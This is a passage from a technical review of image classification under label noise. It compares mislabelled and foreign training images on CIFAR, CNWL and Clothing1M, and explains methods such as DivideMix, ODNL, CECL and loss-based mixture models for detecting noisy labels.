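| EvidentialMix | 91.2 / 90.9 | 94.0 / 93.4 | 94.1 / 94.1 |

ILON's last accuracy falls by 39 points as the noise changes from foreign to mislabelled images, while DivideMix improves slightly. DivideMix improves more when the foreign images come from CIFAR-100, with its best accuracy rising from 89.0% when all the noisy images are foreign to 94.4% when all are mislabelled.

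The runs in which all the noise is ID provide a check on random variation. The choice of foreign images makes no difference in these runs, so the ImageNet32 and CIFAR-100 versions are repeats of the same test. Their best accuracies differ by at most half a point and their last accuracies by about one point. The changes in ILON and DivideMix are well outside that range. The ILON results are less certain, because Wang and colleagues hadn't released their code and Sachdeva and colleagues had to write their own version.

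DivideMix can benefit from images with ID noise because it can reuse them. With 60% ID noise, all 50,000 training images still come from CIFAR-10, and the method can learn from all of them if its pseudo-labels are right. With 60% OOD noise, only 20,000 come from CIFAR-10, and every pseudo-label for the other 30,000 is wrong.

*Towards Robust Learning* tests how much accuracy a network can recover if it knows which labels are wrong. Its experiments used 100 ImageNet classes at 32×32 pixels, with 80% of the labels replaced at random. Mixup, which trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels, reached a best accuracy of 38.9%. A second network, which was given the list of wrong labels, treated those images as unlabelled and supplied its own pseudo-labels, reached 69.1%. Mixup trained on entirely clean data reached 74.8%. Most of the harm from random ID noise therefore comes from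 the labels, and a perfect detector would allow a network to undo it.

The same paper shows that, on one dataset, which kind of noise does more harm depends on the training method. At 80% noise, mixup does better with foreign images (47.4%) than with mislabelled ones (38.9%). The paper's own method, DRPL, finds suspect labels without supervision and replaces them with pseudo-labels. It does better with mislabelled images (61.8%) than with foreign ones (54.1%).

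Relabelling works only if the network can already classify images fairly well. With 80% noise, CIFAR-100 has only 100 clean images per class, compared with 2,000 in the 60% experiments on CIFAR-10. In the 2021 tests by Albert and colleagues, six of the seven methods had a lower best accuracy with 40% out-of-distribution and 40% mislabelled images than with 60% out-of-distribution and 20% mislabelled, even though several of them correct labels. EvidentialMix fell from 28.5% to 24.2%, and its accuracy at the end of training on the 40/40 mix was 1.6%, barely above chance. Jo-SRC, another method designed for both kinds of noise, was the exception and rose from 38.0% to 41.5%.

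Those results at very high noise are not very reliable, though. When Albert and colleagues reported the same comparison in 2022, the early-learning regularisation of Liu and colleagues scored 44.8% at r_out = 0.6 and r_in = 0.2, compared with 31.2% in the 2021 paper. This 13.6-point difference is larger than most of the differences between methods.

### Errors that follow the classes

So far the errors have been uniform, meaning that a wrong label or a foreign image was equally likely to appear anywhere. Real mistakes usually involve similar things. *Towards Robust Learning* imitated this by averaging how often four trained ImageNet networks confused one class with another. For class-dependent ID noise, an image gets the label of a class that these networks often confuse with its own. For class-dependent OOD noise, an image from a similar class outside the 100 replaces the original. If wolf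 were one of the 100 classes and coyote were not, many of the foreign images labelled "wolf" would be coyotes.

The paper gives no test accuracies for plain cross-entropy on these data. The nearest substitute is mixup, which makes no attempt to find errors. These are mixup's best/last accuracies in percent, starting from 74.8 / 74.8 without noise:

| Type of error | Noise | ID noise | OOD noise |
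|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 20% | 67.8 / 62.7 | 69.9 / 65.5 |
| Uniform | 40% | 62.0 / 48.4 | 64.7 / 56.8 |
| Uniform | 60% | 53.8 / 31.3 | 58.5 / 44.8 |
| Uniform | 80% | 38.9 / 12.3 | 47.4 / 26.9 |
| Class-dependent | 10% | 71.6 / 69.7 | 71.1 / 70.8 |
| Class-dependent | 30% | 67.1 / 57.0 | 66.1 / 64.7 |
| Class-dependent | 50% | 52.0 / 37.6 | 60.6 / 56.4 |

When label errors are uniform, out-of-distribution images do less harm than mislabelled ones at every noise level. When the errors depend on the class, both kinds of noise give about the same best accuracy up to 30% noise, but at 50% the mislabelled images do far more harm. At that level, half the images of a class carry the labels of a few similar classes, so the network can learn the pattern in the wrong labels, as when most of the snowy wolves were labelled "fox".

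The paper concludes that class-dependent OOD noise is the least harmful of the four types. For mixup, this holds only for last accuracy: best accuracy is no better than with uniform noise, but the network loses much less of it by the end of training. There is no test of uniform noise at 50%, but the midpoint of the 40% and 60% results is about 61.6 / 50.8 (best / last accuracy), compared with 60.6 / 56.4 for class-dependent OOD noise. The paper's explanation is that coyotes labelled "wolf" help the network learn useful features, and predicting "wolf" for a coyote doesn't damage its predictions for the listed classes. The network also has little need to memorise such images individually, because the wolf pattern already fits them.

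Stated noise rates can be misleading for class-dependent errors. In the same paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, "40%" class-dependent noise changes labels in only four of the ten classes (for example, some trucks become automobiles), so just 16% of the training set is wrong. Plain training had a best accuracy of 88.2% with this noise and 83.3% with 40% uniform noise, which makes class-dependent errors look milder at the same stated rate.

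### Which foreign images do the most harm?

In their 2022 paper, Albert and colleagues found that foreign images from the scene collection Places365 do more harm than those from ImageNet32. With plain training at r_in = 0.2, switching from ImageNet32 to Places365 lowered best accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 58.9% to 53.5% at r_out = 0.4, and from 46.0% to 39.6% at r_out = 0.6. DSOS, a method from their 2021 paper that gives suspected foreign images a flatter label, lost 14.5 points from the same switch at r_out = 0.6. But Jo-SRC and EvidentialMix did slightly better with Places365 at that level, so Places365 isn't more harmful for every method.

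The paper doesn't explain the difference in accuracy. It reports that Places365 images are somewhat harder to separate from CIFAR-100 images in features learned without labels, and attributes this to the lower variety of Places365 images. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that ImageNet pictures, like those in CIFAR-100, mostly show a single object, so the network may learn more that is useful from them, even with wrong labels, than from a picture of a hotel lobby.

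On CIFAR-10 with 60% OOD noise and no ID noise, the DivideMix runs by Sachdeva and colleagues reached 92.5% accuracy when the OOD images came from ImageNet32 and 89.0% when they came from CIFAR-100. ILON's last accuracy was 85.5% with ImageNet32 and 78.0% with CIFAR-100. CIFAR-100 contains buses, pickup trucks and wolves, which a CIFAR-10 network can easily mistake for trucks and dogs, and the experimenters labelled them at random. A bus labelled "frog" therefore interferes with what the network has learned about trucks, almost as a mislabelled truck would.

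Resemblance to a class in the dataset can make an out-of-distribution image more or less harmful, depending on its label. If the dataset includes wolves but not coyotes, a coyote labelled "wolf" does little damage, while one labelled "ship" acts much like in-distribution noise, such as a wolf labelled "ship".

Search engines should mostly produce the milder type, since their results have some connection with the query. The WebVision results in *Towards Robust Learning* support this. With plain training on all the images of the first 50 classes, accuracy peaked at 73.9% and ended at 73.8%. But when Albert and colleagues trained on the mini-ImageNet version of CNWL with 30% web noise in 2021, accuracy peaked at 66.1% and ended at 56.5%. The two experiments used different networks and training schedules, so the cause of the discrepancy is unclear.

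Noise can harm a classifier even when its best and last accuracy are close. On the Stanford Cars version of CNWL, the two stayed within half a point of each other at every noise level, yet best accuracy fell from 90.8% without noise to 80.4% at 30% noise and 43.3% at 80%.

### Bad images or missing clean ones?

Inserting noise also reduces the number of clean images. Stanford Cars has about 42 training images per model of car, so at 80% noise only about eight correct ones are left. Even if a filter removed every bad image, a classifier trained on the rest would be much weaker than one trained on the original set.

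To separate the two effects, suppose A(n) is the accuracy after training on n clean images alone, and A(n, m) the accuracy after adding m bad images. For a dataset of N images, of which n are clean and m = N − n are bad, the total loss of accuracy is

A(N) − A(n, m) = [A(N) − A(n)] + [A(n) − A(n, m)]

The first bracket is the harm from having fewer clean images, and the second is the harm from the bad ones. Measuring the second requires a training run with exactly the bad images removed. This is possible with CNWL because people have checked its web images.

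In their 2024 paper, Albert and colleagues did this on mini-ImageNet at 32×32 pixels, averaging three runs per setting:

| Web noise | Clean images | Trained on everything | Trained on clean images only | Harm from the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40,000 | 56.9% | 60.2% | 3.3 points |
| 80% | 10,000 | 38.5% | 46.2% | 7.7 points |

Both gains are real, since the spread between runs was 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they are small compared with the effect of losing clean images. When the network trains on everything, raising the noise from 20% to 80% lowers accuracy by 18.4 points. With perfect filtering, accuracy still falls by 14.0 points, so about three quarters of the decline comes from having 30,000 fewer clean images.

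In a real web collection, the search engine determines the number of clean images, and the bad images are added to the clean ones rather than replacing them. Detecting and deleting every bad image would therefore gain about 3 points at 20% noise and 8 at 80%, at least for this network and dataset. To recover the other 14 points, the collector would have to download more images.

With perfect knowledge of the errors, a method could also do more than delete images. Deletion suits CNWL, where nearly all the errors seem to be foreign images, but on a dataset like Clothing1M it would discard hundreds of thousands of images whose labels could be corrected. The split into two brackets also assumes a fixed way of training. On Stanford Cars at 80% noise, the 2021 paper reports that adding dropout to plain training raises best accuracy from 43.3% to 61.8% without removing any images.

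### Recognising unfamiliar images after training

Label noise also makes it harder to detect when a new image belongs to none of a trained classifier's classes. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) measured this effect for 20 post-hoc detectors, which compute a score from an already trained network. The simplest, maximum softmax probability, flags an image as unfamiliar if the network's highest class probability is low.

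They started from CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100 (with 20 or 100 classes) and the part of Clothing1M with corrected labels. Each dataset has clean labels and at least one set of real noisy labels, in which 9% to 40% of the labels are wrong. For every real noisy set, they made two synthetic sets with the same error rate, one with uniform errors and one with class-dependent errors, which brought the total to 22 sets of labels, including the clean ones. They trained three types of network on each set with three random seeds and kept both the best and the last version, giving 396 classifiers. The unfamiliar test images came from seven sources, including handwritten digits, satellite photographs and food.

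With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC across all detectors and classifiers fell by more than 5 points. The table gives the AUROC in percent for three of the detectors, using real label noise and the best of the 18 classifiers for each set of labels:

| Detector | CIFAR-10: clean | 9% wrong | 40% wrong | CIFAR-100: clean | 40% wrong | Clothing1M: clean | 38% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
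| Maximum softmax probability | 91.3 | 85.2 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 70.9 | 77.6 | 66.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 93.6 | 90.1 | 86.3 | 83.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 85.5 |
| GRAM | 94.5 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 91.0 | 89.1 |

Detectors that measure distances between features generally performed best under noise. One of these, the nearest-neighbour detector, measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Another, GRAM, compares correlations between features at several layers with the range seen for each class. GRAM's performance depends heavily on the type of network. It did well on a ResNet-18 but often scored below 50%, worse than guessing, on the other two types.

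Humblot-Renaux and colleagues traced much of the decline to images of known classes that the classifier gets wrong. The AUROC is an average over known images, so it splits into one part for those the classifier gets right and one for those it gets wrong. If a is the classifier's accuracy,

AUROC = a × AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) × AUROC(incorrect)

For maximum softmax probability, the median AUROC on misclassified images was about 50%, so the detector typically did little better than chance at telling them from out-of-distribution images. Only four of the 20 detectors had a median of 60% or more on misclassified images, and the others were all at 55% or below. Suppose a detector's AUROC is 92% on correctly classified images and 50% on the others. If the classifier's accuracy is 95%, the overall AUROC is 89.9%. If the accuracy is 60%, the overall AUROC is 75.2%, although the detector is no worse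 on either group of images.

Most detectors also did worse with uniform synthetic errors than with the same number of human ones. On CIFAR-100 with 40% of the labels wrong, nearest neighbours scored 75.7% with the human errors and 71.4% with the uniform ones. The suggested reason is that uniform errors lower the network's confidence everywhere, while human errors are concentrated in certain classes and images, so the network can remain confident about the rest. Classification accuracy did not differ reliably between the two types of error. This conflicts with the earlier finding that human errors in CIFAR-10N can leave accuracy up to 6% lower than random ones do.

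In further tests on bird species and aircraft models, the researchers started from a network already trained on ImageNet. The detectors still performed worse as uniform label noise was added, and they still confused misclassified images with unfamiliar ones. Stopping training early helped almost all of the detectors.

In *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025) proposed NOODLE, a remedy that cleans up the features during training. It first replaces the ordinary loss with one that allows for label errors, for example by estimating how often images of each true class receive each label. It then uses the fact that features of the same class cluster together when the labels are clean, so the features of K classes lie close to a K-dimensional subspace.

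For each batch of images, let H be the matrix with one column of features per image. NOODLE finds the K main directions of H, collects them as the columns of a matrix Q, and splits the features into

H_known = QQᵀH and H_rest = H − QQᵀH

The first part is what the main directions can express, and the second is the remainder. The training loss is

L = L_corrected + λ Σ_j ‖column j of H_rest‖

where λ sets the strength of the second term. Because this term adds up the lengths of the columns without squaring them, it pushes most remainders towards zero but tolerates a few large ones, which suits a batch with a few odd images. After training, a distance score on the features flags unfamiliar images.

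The main measure in their tests is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of known ones, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10 with uniform label noise, averaged over six sources of unfamiliar images, the results were:

| Method | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 60.4% | 62.6% | 76.1% |
| Nearest neighbours, ordinary labels | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% |
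| DivideMix with nearest neighbours | 56.2% | 38.2% | 38.8% |
| Corrected loss (CM) with nearest neighbours | 18.5% | 23.9% | 31.4% |
| NOODLE | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.3% |

NOODLE also did best on human label errors. It accepted 27.9% of unfamiliar images with the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels, compared with 30.9% for the next best method, and 36.5% with CIFAR-100N labels, compared with 43.2%. A method that protects accuracy, such as DivideMix, may do little to help detect unfamiliar images. In the table, DivideMix at 10% noise did much worse than nearest neighbours on a network trained with no correction.

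In Al Azad and Ibrahim's results at 50% noise, correcting the loss accounts for 18 of the 22 points between uncorrected nearest neighbours and NOODLE, and cleaning the features adds the other 4. For loss correction, this doesn't support their argument that methods for noisy labels are largely ineffective when simply combined with a detector. Some of NOODLE's advantage may come from selection, since the main results use whichever version performed best. Two of the rival detectors also scored below 50% AUROC even with clean labels, which suggests their training had failed.

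Both studies put only ID noise in the training set, so they didn't measure how training on out-of-distribution images labelled as known classes affects a classifier's ability to detect unfamiliar images.

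## When are foreign images harmless or useful?

Foreign images lowered accuracy in the CIFAR-100 and CNWL experiments, but each one also replaced a clean image. In *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021) instead added foreign images to a complete training set. They found that such images can be harmless and can even protect a network against wrong labels elsewhere in the set.

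### Adding foreign images to a full training set

They trained a 40-layer network on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. The foreign images came from a collection of 300,000 natural photographs that contained no CIFAR classes. They gave each foreign image one of the ten CIFAR-10 labels at random and kept that label fixed throughout training. Every update used 128 CIFAR-10 images and 128 foreign ones. As a control, they replaced the foreign images with synthetic pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes, again with random labels.

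With clean CIFAR-10 labels, adding a small set of foreign images lowered test accuracy, but the drop faded as the set grew. With 40% of the labels flipped to other classes, a large foreign set raised accuracy above that of plain training. The extra in-class images lowered accuracy in both cases, and with clean labels they also made results vary widely from run to run.

The label counts explain the contrast. With 40% of the labels flipped, 60% of the deer are labelled "deer" and about 4.4% carry each of the other nine labels. If randomly labelled deer are then added until they make up half of the deer in training, the shares become 35% and 7.2%, and the ratio of correct labels to each wrong label falls from more than thirteen to one to about five to one. A randomly labelled photograph of an accordion has little effect on the pattern of labels for deer.

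Half of every batch is foreign whatever the size of the foreign set, so a larger set means that each foreign image is used less often. Over 200 epochs the network trains on about 10 million foreign images, counting repeats, which is about 1,000 times per image for a set of 10,000 but only 33 times for the full 300,000. In an ordinary contaminated training set, the network would train on each foreign image as often as each clean one, which here is 200 times. The most favourable results therefore come from foreign images that the network trains on a sixth as often as the clean ones, and so has less chance to memorise.

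### Does spare capacity explain the benefit?

Wei and colleagues build on a hypothesis from Arpit and colleagues that a network of fixed size takes longer to memorise a larger set of examples. On this view, fitting the foreign images takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use to memorise the flipped labels. As evidence, Wei and colleagues measured the loss on the flipped labels around epoch 140 and found that the network had fitted those labels less when the foreign set was larger.

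That measurement shows a delay but not its cause. Wei and colleagues didn't measure how much capacity the network had left, and anything that disturbs the updates could also make the network slower to fit individual labels.

Given enough epochs, a network can still memorise a finite foreign set. Their method, ODNL (open-set regularisation with dynamic noisy labels), prevents this by drawing a new random label for every foreign image in every epoch. The loss is

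L = L_train + η × (average of −log p_ỹ over the foreign images)

where ỹ is the new label and η sets the weight of the foreign images. These are the test accuracies in percent, averaged over the last five epochs:

| Errors in the original training set | CIFAR-10: plain | CIFAR-10: ODNL | CIFAR-100: plain | CIFAR-100: ODNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% uniform ID noise | 86.9 | 91.1 | 64.9 | 68.8 |
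| 50% uniform ID noise | 69.5 | 82.5 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| "40%" class-dependent ID noise | 78.3 | 90.0 | 48.8 | 58.6 |
| 40% ID noise that depends on the image | 68.4 | 85.4 | 53.9 | 62.5 |

The table reports accuracies at the end of training, when plain training has already led the network to memorise many wrong labels. ODNL's gain would probably be smaller if best accuracies were compared instead. The gain also shrinks when another method already limits memorisation. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, ODNL added 5.5 points to plain training but only 0.3 to Co-teaching, in which two networks select low-loss images for each other.

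### What the gradient argument proves

Wei and colleagues give a second explanation, based on the gradient. For a foreign image, the gradient on the scores is again the prediction minus the label. Averaged over the random labels, it is p_c − 1/k for each of the k classes, which pushes the network towards a uniform prediction. Once the prediction is uniform, the average gradient is zero, but each label drawn still gives a nonzero gradient. With ten classes, that gradient is −0.9 for the score of the drawn label and 0.1 for each of the other nine. Because a new label is drawn each epoch, the disturbance continues throughout training.

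In terms of the network's weights θ, they prove that a foreign image with the random label j adds

z = −(1/p_j) ∂p_j/∂θ

to the gradient of the ordinary training images (leaving out the factor η). They also prove that the average of z equals the gradient of Outlier Exposure, an earlier method that trains a network to give uniform predictions on foreign images. Both proofs are short calculations. The claims about what the noise does to training are arguments supported by experiments:

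- Random pushes help the network settle in a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. Plots of the loss around a few trained networks support this, but the link from flatness to better accuracy is an assumption.
- The pushes don't conflict with the gradients from clean images, because the foreign images are independent of them. This reason can't be right as it stands, since the extra in-class images were independent too and still did harm. The overlap in features is a likelier cause. A random label on a deer changes the same weights that the network uses for other deer.
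- The pushes make the network less confident on unfamiliar images. This follows fairly directly from the average gradient.

The most informative experiment compares ODNL with Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped. Accuracy was 77.9% with plain training, 78.1% with Outlier Exposure and 86.3% with ODNL. At equal weight the two methods have the same average gradient, so the randomness of ODNL's labels probably accounts for most of the gain. The capacity explanation fits this result less well, because labels that change every epoch can't be memorised. The network does best by predicting equal probabilities for all classes on every foreign image, which shouldn't take much capacity.

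The content of the foreign images makes little difference. In one comparison at the same noise level, ODNL reached 82.0% accuracy with real photographs and 80.2% with random pixels. With 5,000 images from CIFAR-100, it reached about 81.6%, however many classes they came from. ODNL seems to work more by disturbing training than by helping the classifier learn from extra images.

### Replacing clean images

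When Wei and colleagues replaced 40% of the CIFAR-10 images with CIFAR-100 images, plain training reached 88.5% accuracy. This was better than the 86.9% it reached with 20% uniform in-distribution noise, but the foreign images still did substantial harm. ODNL, which adds more foreign images, raised accuracy to 91.5%, so the addition helped even though the original errors were also foreign images.

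In the notation used earlier for the harm from bad images, adding m foreign images to a full set compares A(N, m) with A(N). Someone who has a web collection with n clean images and wonders whether to filter it needs to compare A(n, m) with A(n). An August 2026 study, *Forget or Fine-tune?*, appears to make this second comparison. Its subject is machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training images from a finished network without training a new one. As a reference, it also retrained an 18-layer network from scratch on CIFAR-10 without the images known to be bad:

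| ID noise | OOD noise | Clean images left, by the stated rates | Trained on everything | Retrained without the bad images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 35,000 | 95.11% | 93.77% |
| 0% | 60% | 20,000 | 95.11% | 90.98% |
| 30% | 30% | 20,000 | 89.34% | 75.64% |

The paper concludes that foreign images still contribute to what the network learns, and that a smaller training set also hurts retraining. The numbers don't support the first claim, because the two columns seem to come from different sets of clean images. The methods section says CIFAR-100 images replace training images, but the results section says they are inserted and every CIFAR-10 image keeps its correct label. The results section also calls the 95.11% close to the result of training on clean CIFAR-10.

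The identical accuracy at 30% and 60% makes sense if training used all 50,000 clean images both times. But then retraining without the foreign images would also have used all 50,000, and accuracy should have stayed near 95%. Instead, it fell as expected with 35,000 and 20,000 clean images. Most likely, the models in the first column were trained on the full clean set and those in the second were not. If so, the drop measures the effect of the missing clean images and is not evidence about the foreign ones.

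An accuracy of 95.11% with 60% of the training images replaced is also implausible given other results. Wei and colleagues found a larger drop in accuracy with only 40% replaced. Sachdeva and colleagues tested DivideMix with 60% of the images replaced by CIFAR-100 images, and it reached only 89.0%.

By the stated rates, the last row leaves as many clean images as the row above, yet retraining gives an accuracy 15 points lower. Retraining may have left out only the foreign images, in which case mislabelled images would make up about 43% of the remaining set. The 89.34% is also odd, because RoG, which has some protection against noise, scored lower on a similar mix. The experiment is not good evidence for keeping foreign images until someone repeats it with a clear count of the images in each run.

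Judging by the retrained networks' accuracies, about 30,000 clean CIFAR-10 images seem to be enough to reach 93%. Wei and colleagues trained on 30,000 clean images plus 20,000 foreign ones and got 88.5%. If the two networks perform alike on clean data, which is uncertain, the foreign images themselves lowered accuracy by roughly four or five percentage points.

### Class expansion

Foreign images could also help by resembling a known class. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking the Power of Open Set*, trained a network on eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and had it classify images from the other two. It classified nearly all the dog images as cats. In a similar test on handwritten digits, a network classified 7s as 2s but classified 3s as several different digits.

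They then took the foreign images that the network classified with high confidence, added them to the training set under the predicted labels and retrained. Accuracy on the known classes rose, and it rose more on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger dataset. Wan and colleagues call this class expansion, because the class "cat" now includes dogs. They explain the gain by saying that the extra images make the network's representation of each class more general. A dog labelled "cat" adds another example of fur and four legs, which helps the network separate cats from trucks. It also makes cats and dogs harder to tell apart, but a classifier with no class for dogs doesn't have to separate them.

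Unlike the images Wei and colleagues used, these had labels predicted by a network and had passed a confidence filter. Search results for "wolf" can contain similar cases, such as a coyote, but they come mixed with irrelevant images such as zoo maps.

Wan and colleagues built a method on the idea, CECL (class expansion contrastive learning). It first runs an existing method, ProMix, which picks out a clean subset and gives the remaining images new labels. It then averages the features of each class's clean images. A suspect image close enough to the average of its new class joins that class, and the rest serve as "delimiters", which contrastive learning pushes away from every class. They tested parts of the method on CIFAR-100 with 20 classes treated as foreign:

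| Version | 20% uniform noise | 40% class-dependent noise |
|---|---|---|
| ProMix alone | 70.5% | 62.4% |
| With the distance test, no contrastive learning | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| With contrastive learning, every suspect image joins a class | 72.9% | 64.3% |
| CECL without delimiters | 75.9% | 66.7% |
| Full CECL | 77.2% | 68.5% |

The delimiters add between one and two points. The contribution of class expansion is unknown, because the suspect images that join a class include mislabelled images of known classes, whose new labels may be correct. Wan and colleagues didn't test a version that keeps those images and leaves out the foreign lookalikes, which would separate the two effects. Letting every suspect image join a class reduces performance by more than four points, so at most some of the foreign images help. The paper's theorem concerns only the delimiters. CECL also beat its rivals in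 two of three tests on a version of CIFAR-100 without foreign images, so part of its advantage doesn't come from using them.

### A theoretical comparison

Feng, Sebe and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Open-set Noise*, compare the two kinds of noise mathematically. They define the expected error at an image x as

E_x = [1 − P(ŷ | x, known class)] × P(x, known class)

where ŷ is the network's prediction. The harm from noise is the rise in E_x above that of the best possible classifier. They consider one network that has learned the exact proportions of the noisy labels and another that has memorised each label. In both cases they prove that, for the same total noise, an image more prone to OOD noise adds less error than one more prone to ID noise. The proof assumes that nearly every image clearly belongs to one class.

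The second factor in the formula, the probability of a known class, is close to zero for an image that is certainly foreign, so even a confident wrong prediction adds almost no error. It doesn't matter what the network calls an accordion, because the test set contains none. But the analysis changes the label noise at only one image, so it can't show whether memorising the accordion makes the network worse at recognising wolves, which is how foreign images would do harm.

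A second theorem compares giving foreign images uniformly random labels (the paper's "easy" case) with giving them the label of the most similar known class (its "hard" case). Suppose a blurry picture has a 30% probability of being a wolf, 15% a fox, 5% a cat and 50% a coyote, and coyotes are foreign. Random labelling splits the coyote's 50% evenly among the three known classes, which gives 47% wolf, 32% fox and 22% cat. Adding the same amount to every class never changes which is likeliest, so wolf stays ahead. If all coyotes are labelled "fox", fox leads with 65%. A network that learns the proportions is therefore safer with random labels.

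A network that memorises repeats whatever label the picture was given. With random labelling, that label is not "wolf" 53% of the time. If all coyotes are labelled "wolf", the figure is 20%. Memorisation therefore reverses the order, provided that the similar class fits the picture reasonably well.

Feng and colleagues tested this on CIFAR100-O, a dataset that takes both known and foreign classes from CIFAR-100. With plain training from scratch, which ends in memorisation, they got these results:

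| Share of foreign images | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random labels | 84.6% | 80.4% | 77.0% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy, similar labels | 87.2% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 82.9% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images, random labels | 80.4% | 79.3% | 77.3% | 75.4% |
| AUROC for unfamiliar images, similar labels | 77.0% | 72.8% | 69.2% | 66.4% |

At 40%, the choice of labels alone changes accuracy by 11.5 points. Random labels of the kind that Wei and colleagues found harmless on added images do much more damage here.

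Foreign images that do little harm to accuracy can still make the network worse at detecting unfamiliar images. When foreign images are labelled as the classes they resemble, the AUROC for detection falls by more than ten points as their share rises, presumably because training has taught the network to be confident about lookalikes. ODNL redraws the labels of foreign images during training, which stops the network from becoming confident about any of them. On CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped, it raised the average AUROC over ten sources of unfamiliar images from 54.6% to 96.7%, slightly above the 94.2% of Outlier Exposure.

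### Web images at higher resolution

Most of this evidence comes from 32×32-pixel images with labels that an experimenter assigned. Wei and colleagues did not test foreign images that resemble the class on their label, and warn that the results may differ for them. Search engines return many such images.

Removing bad images has helped on datasets with real web errors, including CNWL, though the CNWL test used the same low resolution. *Forget or Fine-tune?* reports that retraining on Food-101N at 256×256 pixels, without the images marked as wrong, raised accuracy from 71.3% to 74.2%. This was a single run, and some of the removed images were probably mislabelled dishes rather than foreign images.

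Wei and colleagues tested ODNL on Clothing1M, using ImageNet pictures as the foreign images after removing every class related to clothes. Best accuracy rose from 70.2% to 72.5%, and final accuracy from 68.2% to 72.4%. Adding ODNL to DivideMix raised best accuracy by 0.6 points, to 74.9%. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they had already learned from these foreign images under their true labels.

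## Why is a high training loss not enough to tell the kinds apart?

Networks usually fit clean samples first, so an image that still has a high loss after a few epochs is probably mislabelled. The small-loss rule therefore treats samples with a low loss as clean and the rest as noisy. This works well for random label errors but less well for a folder of search results, because the loss measures only how far the network's prediction is from the label. An image may have a high loss because another class on the list is correct, no class on the list fits, or the picture is hard to recognise.

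### From a loss to a probability

Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction*, set out a version of the rule that needs no trusted subset:

1. Train on all the images with their given labels for a few epochs, at a high learning rate. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights, and large changes make it harder for the network to fit the details of single images.
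2. Record the cross-entropy loss of every training image against its given label.
3. Fit a mixture model with two parts to the losses, one part for clean samples and one for noisy samples.
4. Use the mixture to compute the probability that each image is noisy.

The mixture describes the spread of losses ℓ as

p(ℓ) = λ_clean p(ℓ | clean) + λ_noisy p(ℓ | noisy)

where the two weights λ add up to 1. The fitting procedure, expectation-maximisation, doesn't need to know which samples are noisy. It starts from a rough guess at the two groups and computes each sample's probability of belonging to each. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the weight, centre and spread of each group, and repeats both steps. Arazo and colleagues stop after at most ten rounds. Bayes' rule then gives the answer for a single sample:

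P(noisy | ℓ) = λ_noisy p(ℓ | noisy) / p(ℓ)

Suppose the losses in the clean and noisy groups each follow a normal (Gaussian) curve. The clean group has weight 0.6, mean loss 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the noisy group has weight 0.4, mean loss 3.0 and standard deviation 1.0. An image labelled "wolf" has a loss of 1.5, which means the network gives "wolf" a probability of 22%. At a loss of 1.5, the clean curve has a height of 0.108 and the noisy curve has a height of 0.130. Multiplying these heights by the weights gives 0.065 and 0.052, so the probability that the image belongs to the noisy group is 0.052 / (0.065 + 0.052), or 44%.

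The probability changes quickly around this point, from 7% at a loss of 1.0 to 95% at a loss of 2.0. A cut-off of 50% corresponds to a loss of about 1.54. If the two curves were exactly right, this cut-off would wrongly flag about 2% of the clean samples and miss about 7% of the noisy ones.

Real losses don't follow normal curves, because clean losses cluster near zero. Arazo and colleagues therefore used beta distributions, which can be lopsided. On CIFAR-10 with 80% label noise, this raised the AUROC for finding wrong labels by about 5 points. Their method then trains the network to match a blend of each image's given label and the network's prediction. The prediction's share of the blend is the probability that the label is wrong, so the given label would make up 56% of the blend for the "wolf" image above.

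### How DivideMix uses the split

Li, Socher and Hoi (2020) went back to Gaussian curves in *DivideMix* because they found that beta mixtures often came out too flat and failed on class-dependent noise. Their method trains two networks, each of which sorts the training set for the other. If a network sorted its own training set and wrongly accepted a mislabelled image as clean, it would keep training on the wrong label. It would memorise that label, the loss would fall, and the image would look clean from then on.

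After a warm-up of 10 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 30 on CIFAR-100, DivideMix repeats these steps in every epoch:

1. Fit a two-part mixture to each network's losses and pass the resulting probabilities to the other network.
2. Put images with at least a 50% probability of being clean in a labelled set, and the rest in an unlabelled set.
3. In the labelled set, blend each given label with the network's prediction, in proportion to the probability w that the sample is clean: w × label + (1 − w) × prediction.
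4. In the unlabelled set, drop the given labels and replace them with pseudo-labels, which are the average predictions of both networks over two altered copies of each image.
5. Sharpen both kinds of label by squaring the class probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, then train with mixup on the two sets together.

Suppose that, in the two-class project, the network being trained predicts 22% wolf and 78% dog for the "wolf" image with a 56% probability of being clean. The blended label is 0.56 + 0.44 × 0.22 = 66% wolf, and sharpening raises this to 79%. If the image's loss were slightly higher, it would go into the unlabelled set, and its pseudo-label would probably be "dog".

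After Li and colleagues redrew 80% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random, DivideMix's best accuracy was 93.2% and its last was 92.9%, compared with 62.9% and 26.1% for plain training. However, they used a small validation set to choose one setting, the weight of the loss on the unlabelled set, separately for each noise level.

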